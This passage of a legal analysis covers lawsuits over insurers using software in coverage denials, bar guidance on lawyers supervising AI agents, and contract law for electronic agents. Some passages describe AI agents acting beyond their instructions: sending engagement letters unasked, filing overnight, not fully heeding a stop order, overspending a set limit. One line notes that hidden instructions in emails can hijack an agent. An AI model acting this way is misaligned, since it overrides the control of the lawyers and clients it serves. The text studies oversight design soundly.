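Producers normally carry errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims such as copyright infringement, but it may not cover claims arising from the use of AI. Dentons advises producers not to assume that a policy covers AI if it does not mention it, and warns that asking the insurer could lead to a refusal. Gilmartin thinks such a policy should in theory cover accidental infringement whether a person or a machine made the image, but says this coverage is largely untested.

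Under AICP's model wording, the agency's indemnity covers infringement and publicity claims but not leaks, so a supplier that pasted a storyboard into a free chatbot would still be liable for the breach of confidence. AICP also tells members to archive their prompts as a defense against infringement claims and not to share them with the agency, but an archive that includes a client's script is another confidential copy that the supplier has to protect and perhaps destroy. A freelance translator who signs an indemnity could never repay a studio for a leaked film, so studios have a strong reason to rely on audits and prior approval.

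## Health plans that promised decisions by clinicians

Some older contracts specify who will do a piece of work, and a company can breach such a term by using software instead, even if the software keeps all information confidential. Members of two large US health insurers have sued, arguing that their plan documents told them a clinician would decide whether to cover their care and that the insurers used software to decide instead. In early 2025, federal judges in Minnesota and California let parts of both suits go ahead.

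UnitedHealth's software uses earlier patients' records to estimate how much care a patient will need. Cigna's software, according to the complaint against the company, checks claims against preset criteria. Neither is generative AI, but the legal argument would be much the same for a chatbot, because the disputed wording refers to people and does not mention technology.

### One sentence in UnitedHealth's plan documents

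Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people, and private insurers sell an alternative called Medicare Advantage. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man with a UnitedHealthcare plan, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), an article by a critic of the industry.

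Lokken's estate and other members filed a class action, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict, in place of doctors, to decide how much post-acute care (nursing or rehabilitation after a serious illness or injury) to cover. The program estimates how much care a patient needs by comparing them with similar past patients. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth made employees follow the program's rigid criteria under threat of dismissal, regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage.

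The members rely mainly on a sentence in their plan documents stating that UnitedHealthcare's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care, based on whether it is appropriate and covered.

### Why the contract claims survived

On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. He had to take the members' allegations as true, so he did not decide whether nH Predict had denied anyone care.

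Medicare members normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue. None of these members had, but Tunheim excused them. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process, so that hardly anyone could finish it. Some patients who went without care had also become sicker or died.

Preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting or overlapping state law, was harder for the members to overcome. Since a 2003 amendment, federal Medicare standards have superseded almost all state law on Medicare Advantage plans. Tunheim dismissed five of the members' seven state-law claims, including those for insurance bad faith and those under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes that require insurers to handle claims reasonably. To decide those five claims, he would have had to judge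 whether the denials, or UnitedHealth's way of reaching them, were reasonable, and Medicare rules already govern both.

The claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith survived because Tunheim would only have to compare UnitedHealth's conduct with its own documents. In June 2025 he clarified that the contract claims covered only breaches of the plan's terms.

UnitedHealth's sentence about staff therefore helped the members more than three state statutes did. If UnitedHealth had written nothing about who makes decisions, it might well have won dismissal of the whole case. But the sentence also limits the members' arguments, because the court can consider only whether UnitedHealth decided in the way it had described, not whether Lokken needed a 20th day of rehabilitation. Insurers' lawyers could also conclude, unhelpfully, that plan documents should tell members less.

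### Cigna's medical directors

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* raises the harder problem of doctors who take part in a decision but barely review the claim. Cigna's software, PxDx, flags claims in which the treatment does not match its criteria. The complaint, which draws on reporting by the news organization ProPublica, alleges that Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each and never opening the patients' files.

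Cigna's policies stated that "a Medical Director" would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had complied because the members themselves alleged that doctors rejected the claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in his March *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plan's plain language.

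Drozd thought Cigna's reading of the plan failed even by the deferential standard that can apply under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. If an ERISA plan gives its administrator discretion to interpret the terms, a judge may overturn the administrator's reading only for abuse of discretion. Ambiguity therefore tends to help the insurer, whereas in an ordinary contract it can count against the drafter. Drozd did not decide whether Cigna was entitled to this deference, because he thought its reading contradicted the plain words of the plan, which is an abuse of discretion.

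But a less extreme practice than the one alleged might satisfy a court. If a Cigna doctor opened each file, looked at the software's result and spent three minutes on the claim, Cigna could reasonably call that a decision by a medical director. A judge who had to defer to Cigna would probably accept that description, even if the doctor almost always agreed with the software. UnitedHealth would get no such deference on the same facts, because the claims in *Lokken* are ordinary contract claims.

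ERISA also affects what members can win. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the members had not identified plan terms that covered their particular treatments. The claim about PxDx went ahead as a breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run the plan in members' interests and according to its terms. That claim lets them seek an injunction changing how Cigna handles claims, but it is not an ordinary claim for damages.

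Three of the six members could not pursue that claim because they could not show that Cigna had used PxDx on them. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three members had received none. The members offered no contrary evidence. Another member, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but said he learned what Cigna was doing only from ProPublica's 2023 article. Members seldom know how an insurer reached its decision, so a promise about who decides is hard to enforce without help from journalists or a court order.

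Cigna (2025) later denied in its answer to the complaint that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label should make little difference, because compliance with the plan's wording depends on what the medical director did.

### The insurers' answer

UnitedHealth's main defense is that nH Predict informs people who then decide. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and nursing facilities and may approve care but not deny it. In this account, a doubtful case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's records without relying on nH Predict. The program estimates things like the length of stay and the help a patient will need at home, so that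 the coordinator can plan the discharge.

If that is accurate, UnitedHealth has kept its word and done slightly more, since the plan's wording would also let nurses and other clinical staff make denials. But UnitedHealth also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates of the reviews at which coverage can end. If the program predicts 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17, a physician may decide the case independently but be deciding it that day because of the program. This would not by itself break a promise that clinicians make the decisions, but it means that a program that "informs" decisions can influence them considerably.

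The members and UnitedHealth disagree most about whether staff were free to depart from the estimate. Potter, citing the health news site STAT, writes that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. If the members prove this and show that the target also affected denials, the physicians' signatures will be much weaker evidence that physicians made the decisions.

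### What evidence would settle it

The most quoted figures about *Lokken* are not very useful for deciding the case. The complaint alleges that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, which social media posts turned into a "90% error rate." Potter reports that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they were probably the ones with the strongest cases. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, more than 80% of appealed denials in 2023 were reversed, so a high rate does not show which insurers used software. More fundamentally, the surviving claims concern who made the decisions, and reversal rates can't settle that because physicians also make wrong decisions.

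The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued March 9, shows more clearly which evidence is useful. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors, the savings on post-acute care it projected from buying naviHealth, and its internal AI review board's oversight of the program. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company must also name the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

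*AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that the judge allowed discovery because the allegations were about whether UnitedHealth followed its contractual promises. The court did not order the insurer to produce the program's source code, data or rules. That is sensible, since whether an insurer kept a promise of human decisions depends more on how people used the program than on how it calculates.

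The order cites a 2024 Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The program may have caused the increase, but UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff, training and procedures at the same time, so stricter staff could also explain it. Records of individual decisions would be more informative, particularly if they showed how long each medical director had a file open, how often the directors departed from the program's estimate, and whether denials clustered around the predicted discharge date.

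### Where the two cases stand

Neither case was close to a trial by December 2026. In Minnesota, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the members until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and gave an expected trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. The court has since moved at least one deadline and asked the parties to propose other new dates.

According to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the members also want to recover a "price premium" that they say people paid for their plans because of how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. This theory suits a claim about who decides, because a member can have paid for physicians' judgment and not received it even if the denial was medically correct. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would in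 effect change a price filed with a regulator. On September 1, the magistrate judge allowed it to amend its answer, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026).

In California, the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on August 12 that dismissed one member's claims and left two named plaintiffs, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. They filed a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on August 24, asking for more time for depositions and class certification. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar class action, according to Potter.

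### Laws that now require a human reviewer

Some laws already required human decisions when the two lawsuits were filed. Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that ERISA preempted a claim based on this section. Drozd held that the section was a law regulating insurance, which ERISA leaves to the states. He reasoned that it changes the bargain insurers may offer, because Californians can no longer buy a cheaper plan in which someone or something other than a licensed professional decides medical necessity.

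California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, explicitly covers AI. Insurers may use AI in their reviews, but the software may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and it may not rely only on data about groups of patients.

Medicare has similar rules. A physician or other suitable professional must review a denial based on medical necessity, and a 2023 regulation requires insurers to consider the individual's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. In guidance from February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers they could use an algorithm to predict how long a patient would need post-acute care, but could not end the care based on that prediction alone. The conduct alleged in *Lokken* is close to what the guidance prohibits.

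The old wording still matters because these laws do not cover everyone. State claims-handling laws probably cannot protect Medicare Advantage members, given Tunheim's reasoning on preemption. They also do not cover plans in which employers pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer them, because ERISA does not let states regulate such plans as insurance. For those workers, a phrase like "by a Medical Director" may be the clearest promise they have that a person will decide their claims.

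### When a job title promises human judgment

Many old documents mention people only because people did the work at the time. A bank leaflet from 1990 might have told customers that a clerk would enter their deposits. If the bank later bought a scanner, customers lost nothing they had relied on, because they cared only about the correct balance. A patient, however, relies on a medical director's training and ability to notice when a patient is unlike the others. A job title is more likely to be part of the promise the more the task depends on judgment about a particular case, and the more the title implies a license or personal responsibility.

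The verb also matters, because "decide" and "determine" refer to judgment, while "process" and "handle" usually do not. "Review" is less clear, since software can review a form for missing fields, but a "review by a physician" is meaningless unless the physician has to look. UnitedHealth's best argument is that its sentence is in the present tense and lacks the word "only", so it merely describes how the company worked. The members can answer that UnitedHealth chose to tell them who would decide, and that they had no other way of knowing. The members have the better argument, though Tunheim has not ruled on it.

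Even a clear promise of human judgment rarely prohibits the use of software. A doctor who reads a computer-generated lab report still makes the diagnosis, but she needs the patient's information, enough time to consider it and the freedom to reject what the software suggests. According to the complaint against Cigna, its doctors had neither the information nor the time. UnitedHealth's staff may have had both, but its members allege that the staff were not free to disagree with the software. Lawyers' duty to supervise raises a similar problem when an AI system drafts their work.

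An insurer whose plan promises a decision by a doctor cannot substitute software, even if the software is more accurate than an overworked doctor. The insurer could try to rewrite the plan for future years where the law allows. The software's accuracy would still affect damages, and a member who received the same answer a careful physician would have given might recover very little.

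## AI agents in law practice and the duty to supervise

The health insurers' documents named the people who would make decisions, and lawyers make a similar commitment when they sign a court filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to a federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the paper's legal arguments have a proper basis. When lawyers began filing briefs that cited cases an AI system had invented, judges could punish them for breaching this existing duty.

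### Invented cases and the lawyer's signature

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline, became the standard warning to lawyers about relying on AI without checking its output. One of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched a court filing with ChatGPT, which supplied cases that did not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking them. When Judge Kevin Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the cases, they filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 under Rule 11. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

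LoDuca had not used ChatGPT himself, but trusting a colleague did not excuse him. Under the rule, the signer is responsible for work that someone else did, so judges could apply it to software without changing its wording.

Rule makers have responded to lawyers repeatedly making the same mistake by spelling out the duty. In Florida, a lawyer who signs a pleading now represents that she has verified its legal authorities, including any that AI produced, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*. New York's court administrators have proposed adding a Part 161 to their rules, on using generative AI to prepare court documents, according to the Asian American Bar Association of New York's *Request for Public Comment from NY Courts on Proposed Rule Changes*.

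California's legislature went further with Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom has signed and which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*). It bars lawyers from filing a paper containing any citation they have not personally verified. The law firm Holland & Knight points out that this covers citations from an associate, a paralegal or an old brief as well as from AI. A partner who relies on an associate to check citations may have to start checking them herself. The scandal over invented cases has therefore changed how California lawyers must supervise people, whereas the Florida rule mostly restates what a signature already meant.

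### Software that acts before anyone checks

A rule about signatures works well for a tool that only writes drafts, because a draft does little harm until someone files it, but an agent may act on the draft itself. The Alabama State Bar illustrates the difference with a discovery response, a party's answer to the other side's request for information. A generative tool drafts the response when a lawyer asks for it. An agent might detect that the firm has opened a new file, draft the response, email it to the client, put the filing deadline in the calendar and update the firm's case records without further instructions. The client may therefore read the draft before the lawyer does.

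An AI agent could even sign a court filing for a lawyer. In federal court, a filing made through a lawyer's electronic account counts as signed by her if she authorized it and her name is in the signature block. If she gave an agent her login and told it to keep the case on schedule, she would struggle to argue that she had not authorized a motion it filed overnight, and her signature would certify that motion even if she had never read it.

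The lawyer therefore has to control what the agent can do before she reviews its work, as well as check the output. Most bar associations that have considered agents have relied on their rule on supervision.

### Rule 5.3

Model Rule 5.3 requires a law firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that keep nonlawyers' conduct compatible with lawyers' professional obligations. A lawyer who directly supervises a nonlawyer must make reasonable efforts to keep the nonlawyer's conduct compatible with those obligations. The rule also makes a lawyer responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or was in charge and learned of it in time to limit the harm but took no reasonable action.

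In 2012 the ABA changed the title of Model Rule 5.3 from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", and the rule's comments cover services such as online storage as well as people. The ABA also relied on the rule in Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI. But the body of the rule still refers to a "person", and its last part assumes that a lawyer can find out what an assistant is doing and step in. A lawyer can do that when a paralegal leaves a draft letter for review, but may not have time when an AI agent writes and sends the letter in seconds.

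If a lawyer did not order a letter and could not have stopped it, the rule, read literally, would make her responsible only for failing to take reasonable precautions, not for the letter itself. Her duty would then depend almost entirely on which precautions count as reasonable, and the bar associations have given different answers.

### Oregon and the unrequested engagement letter

The Oregon State Bar approved *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* in February 2026. The opinion covers chatbots that lawyers use for marketing and for taking on new clients, and it gives the same answer as the bar's cloud-storage opinion, "Yes, qualified".

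The bar applies Rule 5.3 mainly to the company that supplies the chatbot. The lawyer must make sure that the vendor works competently and keeps information confidential, which may mean checking its references, security policies and hiring practices. If the chatbot runs on another company's software, the lawyer should investigate that product too. Some of these checks suit an agency that supplies temporary paralegals better than an AI company, because good hiring at the vendor is weak evidence of how its agent will respond to a stranger who writes to the firm after hours.

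In the bar's main example, a lawyer gives an AI system the goal of turning a website visitor into a client. The system creates one agent to collect the visitor's details, another to draft an engagement letter and a third to enter the information into the firm's records. One of these agents might then send the letter without telling the lawyer. In Oregon, a person becomes a client if they reasonably believe they are one, so the letter could create a lawyer-client relationship that the lawyer never wanted.

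This could leave the lawyer owing duties of competence and diligence to someone whose deadline for suing expires that week, or to someone whose opponent she already represents. Even without a letter, a visitor may tell the chatbot enough to disqualify her from a related case, so the bar advises her to enter such people promptly in her conflict-checking system. The bar also worries about visitors in distress, because Oregon lawyers must not solicit people they know cannot exercise reasonable judgment, and a chatbot may miss signs that a person would notice.

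Oregon's bar recommends clear disclaimers and an automatic alert that lets a responsible lawyer or trained staff review each conversation promptly. The bar also considers it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for actions the chatbot takes on its own.

Reviewing a message soon after it is sent is enough to correct a wrong statement about the firm's past results. It helps much less with an engagement letter, because the recipient may already have stopped looking for another lawyer. Approval before sending would prevent the harm in the bar's example, but the bar recommends it less strongly than it recommends checking the vendor.

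### California: more autonomy, more oversight

In the August 2025 letter that prompted the State Bar's proposed rule changes, the California Supreme Court also told the bar to consider guidance on "agentic AI". The bar's working group then watched live demonstrations of agents, according to Mohebbi and Brewer.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the bar's trustees approved in May, includes a section on agents. The section's central principle is that lawyers must provide more oversight when a system has more autonomy. They must understand how far the system can act on its own, when it may act without a prompt, which data it can reach and what safeguards will prevent errors. Because developers update these systems, lawyers must reassess them periodically.

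Under the guidance, lawyers must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice, prepare and file pleadings or otherwise act as a client's representative "without meaningful lawyer supervision". They must not let it send client information outside the firm on its own without safeguards and human review. They also must not let AI systems "autonomously file documents", communicate with a court or make representations for them. An agent could presumably still submit a motion that the lawyer had read and approved, since it would not be filing autonomously.

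California bases these duties on competence rather than Rule 5.3. The bar explains in a footnote that a lawyer must supervise "technological agents" as part of the duty of competence, and that it uses "supervise" in the ordinary sense unless it is discussing the specific rules on supervision. This avoids treating software as a person, but it may weaken enforcement, because California's competence rule prohibits only incompetence that is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. A lawyer whose ordinary carelessness lets an agent go wrong once might not break that rule, whereas one careless failure to supervise a paralegal could be enough to break Rule 5.3. Other rules would still apply if the agent leaked a client's secrets or misled a court.

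### The comments that leave agents out

The State Bar of California's March 2026 draft comments on the conduct rules would have required lawyers to review and verify "any output" of the technology they used (LawNext, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*, 2026). The June version would require them to exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of their use of the technology, including inputs and outputs. The proposed comment on Rule 5.3 would require lawyers to instruct and supervise their nonlawyer assistants in using technology such as AI. Rule 5.3 therefore covers a paralegal who uses an agent, but not the agent itself.

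Stephens (2026) sharply criticizes the omission in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*. He works for Steno, a company that sells services to lawyers, and argues that duties designed for supervised tools with a single output do not fit systems that carry out many steps. A lawyer who has to verify every step must redo the work and loses the benefit of the agent, but if she has to verify only the final document, she may miss errors from earlier steps she never saw.

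Stephens exaggerates slightly when he writes that the court instructed the bar to draft formal rules. In its letter, the court told the bar only to consider changes. He also quotes the March wording, which the committee had replaced on June 12, three weeks before his article appeared. But the new wording does not remove his objection, and its "all aspects" may be broader than the earlier "any output".

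California has not adopted any version. The State Bar of California is now taking public comments for a third time, and the state's Supreme Court would have to approve the result. Mohebbi and Brewer explain that the bar will rely on guidance and revised comments to the existing rules until AI raises problems that those rules do not adequately address.

### Alabama, New York and Florida

Alabama's bar is the most direct about how to classify AI, which it considers "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant". It says a lawyer should supervise AI much as she does paralegals and law clerks, and review its drafts as she would a new associate's first draft, for substance as well as typing errors. Oregon lets trained staff review a chatbot's conversations, but Alabama warns against leaving AI entirely to nonlawyer staff, who may not recognize a misstatement of law.

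For AI agents, the Alabama State Bar recommends a documented human checkpoint before any action, a written list of what the agent may do autonomously, and regular audits of its activity logs. The first two are hard to reconcile, because an agent that needs approval for every action has no autonomous tasks to list. The bar may mean that an agent can research, sort and draft by itself but must stop before it affects anyone outside the firm. That reading is sensible, but the bar's example also includes changes to the calendar and case records, which happen inside the firm.

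The bar also reprints ten "commandments" for legal agents by Steven Cordero of the law firm Akerman. An agent should, for example, accept prompts only from the attorney and not hallucinate. A developer can design for these goals but cannot guarantee that an agent will meet them. An agent that reads a firm's email will read messages from strangers, some of whom may hide instructions in them. Cordero and the bar both accept that such principles will not replace a lawyer's oversight.

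The New York State Bar Association's October 2026 guidelines give agents their own heading, Guideline 9E, "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". It follows Guideline 9D, which covers supervision of nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems. Unlike California, New York thus places its guidance on agents alongside the supervisory duties, and it distinguishes agents by their authority to act.

Florida's proposed opinion is the most recent. Robert reports that under the proposal, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Florida's 2024 opinion on generative AI had already told lawyers not to delegate the negotiation of claims. The proposal also shows how one harmless instruction can lead to many other tasks. An agent with broad access that manages a lawyer's calendar could assign other agents to read her email, record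 and transcribe her meetings, notify the people invited and draft agendas. Each task carries its own risks. Recording a client meeting, for example, could expose privileged conversations. Lawyers should therefore tell clients when an agent is recording them and when they are communicating with an AI program.

A committee of the Florida Bar's board was due to vote on the proposal in the week of December 7, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

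The table compares four of these documents.

| State | What the agent is treated as | What should happen first | What is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | A vendor's service, supervised under Rule 5.3 | A lawyer's approval of autonomous actions, as a matter of prudence | No list, but the chatbot should not give legal advice |
| California (guidance) | Technology, supervised as part of competence | Human review of legal advice, legal determinations, filings and client information leaving the firm | Filing documents, communicating with a court or making representations autonomously |
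| Alabama | A nonlawyer assistant | A documented human checkpoint before any action | Delegating legal judgment, negotiation or strategy |
| Florida (proposed) | A system that pursues goals with limited human supervision | Notice to clients who communicate with AI or whom an agent records | Depositions, negotiating claims and anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgment |

Florida's ban on negotiation by AI agents still lets an agent relay offers that a lawyer has decided on. A lawyer handling 200 small debt claims might set a settlement figure for each and have an agent send the offers and report the replies. She is the one negotiating as long as she decides on every offer. If she gives the agent a range and lets it bargain, the agent is negotiating, and both Florida and Alabama would object. California might accept the bargaining if her supervision was "meaningful", which the guidance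 does not define.

### Whether the old rules are enough

*Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (National Law Review, 2026) describes Alabama's view that AI creates no new duties as part of a growing national consensus. There is a good case for this view, because no state's bar would accept an AI agent's involvement as an excuse for filing a motion the lawyer had not read.

A standalone rule would also need a definition of agents, which could soon be out of date. Jonathan Morris, a Los Angeles lawyer, makes this point in a letter to the State Bar, *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals* (Morris, 2026). The FDIC's definition of an "open environment" illustrates the danger, since it wrongly describes ChatGPT as publicly available code.

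Others want the rules amended to address AI. Colorado's Supreme Court invited comments in 2025 on amendments that would do so explicitly (Pogoriler, 2025, *Comment on Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct*). Law360 reports that the New York City bar committee that wants a framework in the Model Rules starts from the premise that AI tools "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment". Few defenders of the existing rules would disagree with that premise, so it does little to support changing them.

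The existing rules probably settle who is responsible for an AI agent's actions, but not when the lawyer has to step in. For an intake agent, Oregon's advice describes the lawyer's approval as prudent, while Alabama's says she should have a checkpoint before any action. Both states base their advice on a rule about nonlawyers. A disciplinary authority would struggle to punish an Oregon lawyer for omitting a step that her bar only recommended. Rule 5.3 adds to the uncertainty because it makes a lawyer responsible for an assistant's act mainly when she knew about it.

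A short comment stating which acts require approval could fix this without changing the rules, and Morris has drafted something close to it. Under his draft, reasonable measures may include human approval before material external communications, filings, advice or irreversible actions. Individual lawyers could rely on tools their firm has approved unless they see warning signs, and the firm's managers would be responsible for choosing and configuring those tools. This largely answers Stephens's question about who supervises a system that runs overnight. The lawyer who set the task supervises the work, and the managers are responsible for the system's permissions.

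Senate Bill 574 is new, but it was written mainly to address invented citations. It prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Holland & Knight reads this as allowing AI to help with research, drafting and similar work as long as lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgment. On that reading, a lawyer whose agent sends clients unreviewed legal advice has probably broken the statute, which is binding, unlike the State Bar's guidance. But the prohibition does not help much when an agent calendars the wrong deadline or emails a file to the wrong person, because neither is obviously the practice of law.

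The same statute sets a stricter rule for arbitrators, the private judges whom parties hire to settle disputes. They may not delegate "any part" of their decision-making process to generative AI. Under this wording, Cigna could hardly have argued that a doctor's click at the end of the process made the decision a human one. The wording could also prohibit minor uses, such as having software rank the parties' arguments by importance.

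### Approving every act

A lawyer cannot properly review everything an agent does. An agent that sorts 5,000 documents for a lawsuit makes at least 5,000 choices, and a lawyer who spent 30 seconds on each would need almost 42 hours, so the agent would save her little time. People also review less carefully when they get too many requests for approval. If the allegations against Cigna are true, its doctors barely looked at the denials they approved, and a lawyer who receives 300 requests a day may not do much better. Her approval of every action would be logged even if she had considered few of them.

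Stephens suggests an exception under which verifying the final output would be enough. This conflicts with his warning that the final output can hide earlier errors. An agent might prepare an accurate chronology of a dispute but omit the one email that damages the client's case, and a lawyer who checked every entry against its source would not notice the omission.

Morris rejects both extremes. He would make review proportionate to the risk, which depends on how important the task is, how much autonomy and access the system has, whether its sources are traceable, whether anyone outside will rely on the result, what an error could cause, and whether an action can be reversed. For the chronology, a lawyer could read a random sample of the documents that the agent left out. Lawyers already do this when software sorts documents for a lawsuit, so the old duty of reasonable care can accommodate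 supervision by sampling.

Alabama's discovery example is a useful test of his approach. The agent can draft the response without permission, since the lawyer will read it before anyone relies on it. It should not email the draft to the client until the lawyer has read it, because the client may take it as legal advice. Updates to the case records are easy to reverse, so an occasional check should be enough.

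The calendar entry is harder to classify because it stays inside the firm and anyone can correct it, so a rule that covered only external or irreversible acts would miss it. But a wrong deadline can lose the case, and nobody may notice the error until the real deadline has passed. Morris's factors cover this situation because they include the consequences of error. His list of acts that need approval omits calendar entries, which is a reason to treat the list as examples. A firm could have a person confirm every deadline, as careful firms did long before AI.

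Limiting what an agent can do is often better than approving what it does. If the intake system in Oregon's example can save an engagement letter as a draft but cannot send email, the lawyer does not have to watch it. Such a limit is more reliable than Alabama's written list of permitted tasks, because a list in the firm's policy manual does not stop the software from doing other tasks. Even a direct order to stop did not fully work in *Capconvert v. Brown*.

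Permissions should also cover what an agent may read. Most of the proposed checkpoints come before an agent sends or files something, but in *Airbnb v. Tillman* the violation was giving an agent access to a folder of confidential files. Approving every outgoing message would not have prevented it. California's guidance deals with this better than the other documents because it tells lawyers to limit an agent's access to email, client files and other internal systems, where information from one client's matter could leak into another's.

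These controls take time and some technical skill. The Alabama State Bar suggests that firms consider appointing an AI compliance coordinator, which in a one-lawyer office would be the lawyer herself. She may have to depend on the vendor's default settings, and if she cannot tell what an agent is able to do, she will find it hard to show that she supervised it reasonably. A tool that only produces drafts may be safer for her.

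Careful supervision protects a lawyer from discipline, but she may still owe duties to outsiders. If an agent sends an unrequested engagement letter, Oregon's bar might accept that she took every reasonable precaution. The recipient could still have become her client, because that depends on what the recipient reasonably believed.

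## Who is bound when software makes a statement or a deal

A lawyer can gain a client through a letter written entirely by an AI agent, and a business can owe a customer money because of a message that nobody there wrote or read. Much of the law on this predates generative AI. It is hardest to apply when software makes a deal its user never wanted.

### Contracts without a human decision

Two of the English cases behind the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) show how judges first handled contracts made by machines. In 1971 Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. In 2007 the High Court applied similar logic to software that calculated insurance quotes and issued policies automatically. The policies bound the insurers even when the insurers did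 not know about them, because the insurers had chosen to do business that way.

Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which follows the model wording, allows two parties' software, or "electronic agents", to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". Software and a person can also form a contract, for instance when a shopper clicks a button she knows will complete an order.

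The Act treats an electronic agent as just a machine. The drafters explained that the intention required by contract law comes from programming and using the machine, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. If a company programs a computer to reorder stock when supplies run low, the order is the company's, just as if an employee had typed it. The drafters also foresaw that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

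The Act treats human errors more generously than software errors. A shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website can cancel if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. But if her AI agent orders 1,000 by mistake, the drafters' comments class this as a system error, so she can usually rely only on the general law of mistake. By delegating the purchase, she probably gives up a protection that the contract could not have removed.

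### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

AI agents are software, but in law an agent is a person who acts for someone else. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, agency arises when one person agrees to have another act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. The agent then owes the first person fiduciary duties, such as loyalty.

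Software cannot consent or owe duties. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a law student's note from Duke University, cites a comment in the Restatement under which computer programs can be neither principals nor agents. The comment treats programs "at present" as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Powell argues that this wording leaves room for change, and that the law should recognize autonomous systems as persons. But legal personhood would do little for a customer with a complaint unless the system had money to pay her.

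The distinction matters most when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a traveler tells a human assistant to spend no more than $2,000 on a hotel, and he books one for $5,000. He had no actual authority, because he could not reasonably have believed she wanted that booking. She may still have to pay if she led the hotel to think he had authority, but she can seek compensation from him. If an AI agent makes the same booking, the tool theory treats it as the traveler's own act, whatever limit she set. This is simpler for the hotel but harsher for the traveler, who can seek compensation only from the company that supplied the software, probably under terms that limit its liability.

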